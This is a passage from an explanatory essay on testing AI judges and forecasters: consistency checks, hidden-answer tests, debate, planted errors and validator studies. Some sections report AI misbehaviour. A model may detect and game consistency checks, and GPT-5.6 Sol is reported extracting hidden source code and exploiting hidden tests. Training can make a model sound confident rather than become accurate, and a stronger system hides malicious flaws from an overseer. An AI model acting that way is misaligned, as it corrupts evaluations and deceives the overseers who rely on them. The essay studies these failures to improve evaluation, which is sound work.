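These measures most obviously reward dogmatism. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. Similarly, an advocate of closing maternity wards who is certain that every closure succeeds will never contradict himself, while a careful doctor who weighs each case afresh sometimes will. Dragonevskiy found signs of this in Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. It showed almost no incoherence when he asked questions in a single format, but nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. Asking the same question in Russian and English revealed contradictions that the single-format tests had missed.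 These were largest on subjects the model did not know well, such as the heights of mountains.

Excessive caution can also pass some tests. Someone who always answers 50% will pass the checks for opposite questions, rewording and expected evidence, but will fail the conditional check, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. Using many different checks therefore helps, but no number of them will detect the dogmatist, whose probabilities are consistent with one another.

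Rigid rules have the same advantage. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then made their criminal records better or worse. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. The same model failed much more often on forecasts. The researchers think it did better on bail because the descriptions contained only a few facts, so it could apply a simple rule. A rule that refused bail to everyone with a previous conviction would have passed every test, even if it was unjust.

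A system may also detect that its consistency is being checked. GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities added up when it was shown all the questions together, and a system that remembers earlier conversations could do the same with questions asked separately. Testers can make the check harder to detect by asking related questions in separate sessions, mixed with unrelated ones. A developer could also train a model on the published checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that models could learn to exploit consistency scores in this way, and suggest having an adversary look for new checks that the model is likely to fail.

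A check can also make the opposite error and penalise a sensible answer. Two versions of a question may seem equivalent to the tester but differ in a detail that matters, such as whether "by 2035" includes the year 2035. Fluri and colleagues checked their reworded questions by hand but accept that they may have missed some differences. A remark added to a question may also be relevant. A user who is optimistic about a stock might know something, so a forecaster could reasonably give a slightly higher probability that the stock will rise, provided that it lowered the probability of the opposite event by the same amount.

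### What a contradiction proves

Consistency checks do prove one thing beyond doubt: answers that contradict each other cannot all be right. The proof even has a size. Suppose the health authority asks the system three further questions about the ward. The system puts the chance that the larger hospital will lose many of its night staff at 30%. It gives a 40% chance that complications will fall if that happens, and a 75% chance if it doesn't. Together these answers imply

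0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 64.5%

but the system had said 70% when asked directly. The true probability, whatever it is, cannot equal both. The errors in the two estimates must add up to at least 5.5 percentage points, so one of the estimates is wrong by at least 2.75 points.

Potash tested seven models on problems of this kind, where the answer depends on something the model has to infer, such as whether a news source is careful. He knew the correct probabilities, so he could compare contradictions with errors. The direct and combined estimates differed on average by only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Other models did worse, mainly on problems that described probabilities in words or linked several claims. Longer reasoning did not help, and the two most consistent models wrote the least.

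Within every model, larger contradictions went with larger errors, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. When the two estimates were far apart, the direct answer's average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large as when they nearly matched, though the two best models had only six such cases between them. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because two estimates can't be far apart if both are close to the truth. It is still useful because it identifies doubtful answers without an answer key.

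Potash also asked some questions in three different wordings to find out which contradictions were only noise. If the gap between the two estimates varies with the wording, some of it will remain by chance even after averaging over three wordings. He subtracted this part:

persistent gap² = average of (mean gap over three wordings)² − noise² / 3

Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash both had an average gap of 0.26 in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). After the correction, GLM's gap was 0.11, which is small enough to be due to chance, while Gemini's was 0.28. The corrected gap can exceed the average because squaring gives large gaps more weight. Averaging several answers should therefore remove much of GLM's inconsistency but little of Gemini's.

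A contradiction doesn't show which answer to change. When a model's estimates were far apart, the one built up from parts was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5. So the health authority can't just replace 70% with 64.5%. It can ask the larger hospital how many of its night staff are likely to leave and check the 30% against the reply. If the real figure is closer to 14%, the other two answers imply a 70% chance that complications will fall, and the contradiction disappears.

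## Testing the scoring methods on questions with hidden answers

Potash could link contradictions to errors only because he knew the correct probabilities and kept them from the models. A tester can check any scoring method this way by hiding known answers from the judges, having them score as if nobody knew the answers, and comparing their verdicts with the truth. The solar cell study did this for AI judges.

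### Sandwiching and debate

In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching, so called because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Non-experts try to get correct answers with the model's help, although it knows more than they do and may be wrong. Experts, who know more than the model, take no part until the end, when they mark the results. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic ran a simple version in 2022, with exam questions and with stories that people had little time to read. Participants who could question an unreliable chatbot did better than both the chatbot alone and people without it.

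Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and they are getting harder to find. Debate experiments avoid this problem by hiding information from the judge. Two debaters read a story and argue for different answers to a question about it, while the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. The tester knows the correct answer because the person who wrote the question read the whole story. In 2023 Michael and colleagues tried this with human debaters, and the judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases.

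Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in 2024. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. For weaker AI models as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the test to mathematics, logic and other subjects. Debate again beat a single adviser, but it clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. The reviewers of a sixty-page analysis fall somewhere between judges who lack the debaters' information and judges who share it, because they have the same documents as the author but too little time to read them.

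Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how often oversight succeeds as the gap in ability between a supervisor and a stronger system widens. When the gap was 400 Elo points, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% of the time in a game where the stronger system hid a malicious flaw in a computer program. Debate therefore seems to help a judge who is somewhat weaker than the debaters, but the accuracies from 2024 are little evidence of how well it works when the judge is far weaker.

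### Planted errors

A judge's average accuracy depends on which answers the tester uses. Suppose the better-written answer is correct in 90 of 100 pairs. A judge who always picks the better-written answer will be right 90% of the time, which looks excellent, but will be wrong on all ten pairs where the worse-written answer is correct. A planted-error test consists of pairs like those ten. The tester puts a mistake into a polished answer and pairs it with a plain answer without the mistake.

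*RM-Bench* (2024) did this for reward models, the programs that predict which answer people will prefer. Its authors paired correct answers with versions containing a subtle error, and wrote each in three styles, from short plain text to a long answer with headings and lists. The best reward model had an average accuracy of 70.1%, which broke down as follows:

| Style of the two answers | Correct answer chosen |
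|---|---|
| Correct answer more polished | 89.0% |
| Same style | 74.7% |
| Wrong answer more polished | 46.6% |

The model therefore did slightly worse than chance, choosing the polished wrong answer more than half of the time. Developers have trained many better judges since 2024, but any of them could have the same weakness without it showing in their average score.

The health authority could run this test on its own reviewers. It would start with an analysis of an earlier closure, one that specialists have checked, then swap the complication rates of two hospitals so that the conclusion no longer follows, and have an editor improve the prose. Some pairs should have the error in the plain version instead; otherwise reviewers could pass by distrusting anything well written. The test covers only mistakes that somebody thought of planting, so a reviewer who passes it may still miss others.

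### Screening answers to unsolved questions

*UQ* tested its validators on questions with hidden answers before using them on unsolved questions. Its 500 unsolved questions come from about three million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers kept popular questions that had gone at least two years without an answer, used AI models to remove vague or easy ones, and made the final selection by hand.

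A candidate answer must pass three stages. An AI model first reads the answer alone and guesses what question it answers, which exposes answers that don't address the question asked. The model then looks for factual and logical mistakes, and finally judges whether the answer is correct and complete. It repeats each stage three times, and a single failure eliminates the answer.

For the hidden-answer test, the researchers used 500 AI-written answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test with a known key. The percentages they report imply that 65 of the answers were correct, and give these counts:

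| Validator | Accepted | Correct among those accepted | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asked once whether the answer is correct | 445 | 59 | 21.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, all three stages, both must agree | 40 | 16 | 85.4% |
| Rejecting every answer | 0 | 0 | 87.0% |

A program that rejected every answer would have been right more often than the best validator, because 87% of the answers were wrong. The share of right verdicts is therefore a poor measure here. The best validator is still useful: 40% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 13% of all answers, so an expert who checks only the accepted answers will waste less time. However, it also rejected 49 of the 65 correct answers.

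The validators were much worse at ranking models. Five models had written the answers, and their order changed erratically from one validator to the next. Only the strongest of the six validators compared reproduced the true order. Someone without the answer key could not have known which ranking to believe, so *UQ* ranks models only by answers that people have verified.

Of the 500 unsolved questions, 144 received at least one answer that passed. By 22 September 2025, people had checked answers to 91 of these questions and found correct ones for 10 (11%), six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited references that do not exist, and the validators could not look references up. The 11% rate is probably too low, because it is easier to prove an answer wrong than right, so experts finished checking the wrong ones sooner. The rate for all 144 questions could range from 7%, if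 none of the other 53 had a correct answer, to 44%, if all of them did.

### Letting models attack each other's answers

*UQ* still needs an expert to certify each whole answer. Marro and colleagues propose a method for cases where nobody can do that, and people settle only disputes about particular steps. One AI model writes a question and answers it. Any other model can object that the question is badly posed or the answer is wrong, and one upheld objection removes the question. If the question survives, a second model answers it, and the first must either accept that answer or point to a specific error, such as by giving a counterexample. The first model can also object that a crucial step is missing, so the second can't win with an answer that is impossible to follow.

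A panel of models that are not involved in the dispute votes on each objection. If they disagree, a person decides, looking only at the disputed step and the arguments about it. An answer that survives counts as a win for the model that wrote it. The rankings come from a version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

ln(odds that the answer survives) = answerer's strength − author's strength − extra difficulty of this question

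If the answerer's strength is 2, the author's is 0.5, and the question is 0.5 harder than that author's usual ones, then the answer has a 73% chance of surviving. The computer estimates all three quantities from the results, so nobody has to rate a question's difficulty in advance.

With eight models and mathematical questions, the rankings were stable when the researchers resampled the data, and they correlated well with scores on ordinary tests. They also changed little when weaker models replaced the human adjudicators. The comparison with ordinary tests is itself a hidden-answer check, and it has to rely on tests that people can still mark.

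The method assumes that wrong answers contain short errors that someone can check in isolation. This is reasonable for proofs and programs, but Marro and colleagues say it fails for subjective questions. An analysis of the maternity ward could give the longer drive too little weight without making an error in any single step. The method also requires somebody to notice the error. If the model that wrote a question shares the answerer's misconception, it will accept the wrong answer, and a unanimous panel with the same misconception can reject a valid objection before any person sees it. This is a serious weakness because models tend to choose the same wrong answers.

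### Certifying a judge without any labels

de Wynter (2025), in *Algorithmically Establishing Trust in Evaluators*, tries to do without hidden answers altogether. The No-Data Algorithm borrows from cryptography, where one party can convince another that it knows a secret by answering random challenges.

A judge gives an item a yes-or-no label and then produces a second item that should receive the same label for the same reasons. A verifier picks one of two challenges at random. One checks whether the parts of the two items match on each criterion in a rubric, and the other checks whether the two items have the same overall pattern of results. The judge must commit to the second item before it learns which challenge is coming. de Wynter proves that a judge who does not know how to label the item gets through a round with probability 1/4, and through *r* rounds with probability

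(1/4)^r

After the three rounds used in the experiments, this is 1/64, or about 1.6%.

The proof assumes that the correct label follows from the rubric and a fixed rule for combining its criteria. When the real rubric is unknown, a tester can substitute one, but de Wynter notes that the guarantee then applies only to the substitute. The algorithm can therefore show that a judge applies a rubric faithfully, even if the rubric is bad. In the example of the pregnant woman with a headache, the dangerous answer scored 14 points and the safe one 11. If the pass mark were 12, a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would pass the dangerous answer and fail the safe one, and the algorithm would certify that judge. The method is useful for sorting texts by an agreed definition, but it can't establish whether a forecast or a piece of moral advice is good.

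### METR's tasks without an automatic score

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements of AI abilities. Most of METR's tasks have answers that a program can check, but the update also covers work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's own researchers scored the designs. They considered none of the designs useful. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 still reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the bar is apparently somewhat below what METR would use. The task has no answer key, but the graders design such tests for a living and would have been the ones to use them, so their verdict is more informative than a stranger's preference.

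In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This was probably the dataset by Cooper and colleagues, which METR (2026) also used in September to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before its release. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes one way of scoring models on it. The model reads a position and a critique of it, and rates the critique from 0 to 1 on seven qualities without seeing the human expert's ratings. Its penalty is a weighted sum of the differences between the two sets of ratings:

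| Rating compared | Weight |
|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.5 |
| Centrality × strength | 0.2 |
| Clarity | 0.1 |
| Correctness | 0.1 |
| Irrelevant material | 0.05 |
| Focus on a single issue | 0.05 |

Centrality is how much the attacked point matters to the position, and strength is how well the attack succeeds. The two are multiplied, so a strong attack on a side issue scores low. Suppose the expert gives such an attack 0.2 for centrality, 0.9 for strength and 0.3 overall, while a model gives it 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. If they agree on everything else, the penalty is 0.5 times the 0.5 gap in overall ratings plus 0.2 times the 0.63 gap in the products, or about 0.38. When the expert finds a critique unclear, only overall quality and clarity count, each with a weight of 0.5.

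This is set up like a hidden-answer test, but the hidden answer is one expert's opinion, so it has the same weakness as a panel's answer key.

### Questions with answers may be different

A question has a known answer because somebody managed to answer it, so the questions available for testing a judge are probably easier than those for which the judge is needed. This matters even if the judge's skill carries over perfectly. *UQ*'s best validator accepted 24.6% of the correct answers to exam questions and 5.5% of the wrong ones. With 13% of the answers correct, 40% of those it accepted were right. If only 2% of the answers to harder questions are correct, the same validator will be right about

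(0.02 × 0.246) / (0.02 × 0.246 + 0.98 × 0.055) = 8%

of those it accepts. A tester should therefore report the two acceptance rates separately, and users can work out what they imply for their own questions.

The acceptance rates may also change on harder questions, because errors in the answers are harder to spot. *UQ* tested this on 30 Stack Exchange questions that did have answers, and the validators' accuracy was similar to that on the exam. But a sample of 30 can miss a large difference, since a measured accuracy of 70% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. These questions may also be easier than the unanswered ones, since someone had managed to answer them. With more answered questions, a tester could sort them by how long people took to find the answer and check whether the judge gets worse as the questions get harder.

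Even when an answer key is available, it may cover only part of what matters. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), AI agents worked on 18 real programming tasks. They often wrote code that functioned correctly but was not usable as written, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low quality, so automatic scoring may have overrated them. Those agents dated from early 2025, but the problem has not disappeared. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

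### Training on a score can break it

A scoring method can pass a hidden-answer test and then fail once developers train models to raise the score. Suppose graders add marks for a confident tone. Among twenty models not yet trained this way, true quality varies by about 10 marks and the bonus for tone by only about 1 mark. If quality and tone are unrelated, the correlation between score and quality will be 10/√(10² + 1²), or 0.995, and a tester will conclude that the graders are almost perfect.

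Suppose a developer then trains one of these models on the graders' marks. The model can learn to sound confident more easily than it can learn medicine. If the bonus for confidence rises by 11 marks while quality falls by 4, the score rises by 7 even though the model has become worse. The earlier validation was accurate for the models it covered, but none of them had been trained in a way that rewarded exploiting the graders' weakness. In experiments, training on human approval and on rubrics has produced this pattern. The forecaster that researchers patched to be consistent is a milder case, since its consistency improved but its accuracy did not.

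A capable model may also find the hidden answers, which would make them useless as a check. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer, and in another its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. The model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts. METR's summary does not establish that training on test scores caused the cheating.

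Debate may remain more reliable than advice from a single model when models are trained to persuade the judge. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained models to win debates about stories and found that this training made judges more accurate. Accuracy did not improve when they trained a single adviser to persuade the judge. Learning to mislead may be less rewarding in a debate because the opponent gains by exposing false claims. The experiment tested reading comprehension, where a quotation can settle an argument, so it only modestly supports using debate on harder questions.

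A developer who trains on a score should therefore repeat the hidden-answer test during training, using the model's current answers to questions not used in training. If judges accepted 10% of the model's wrong answers before training and accept 30% afterwards, part of the rise in its score comes from the judges' mistakes. The developer should also plant new errors, because the trained model may have learned to make mistakes unlike the old ones.
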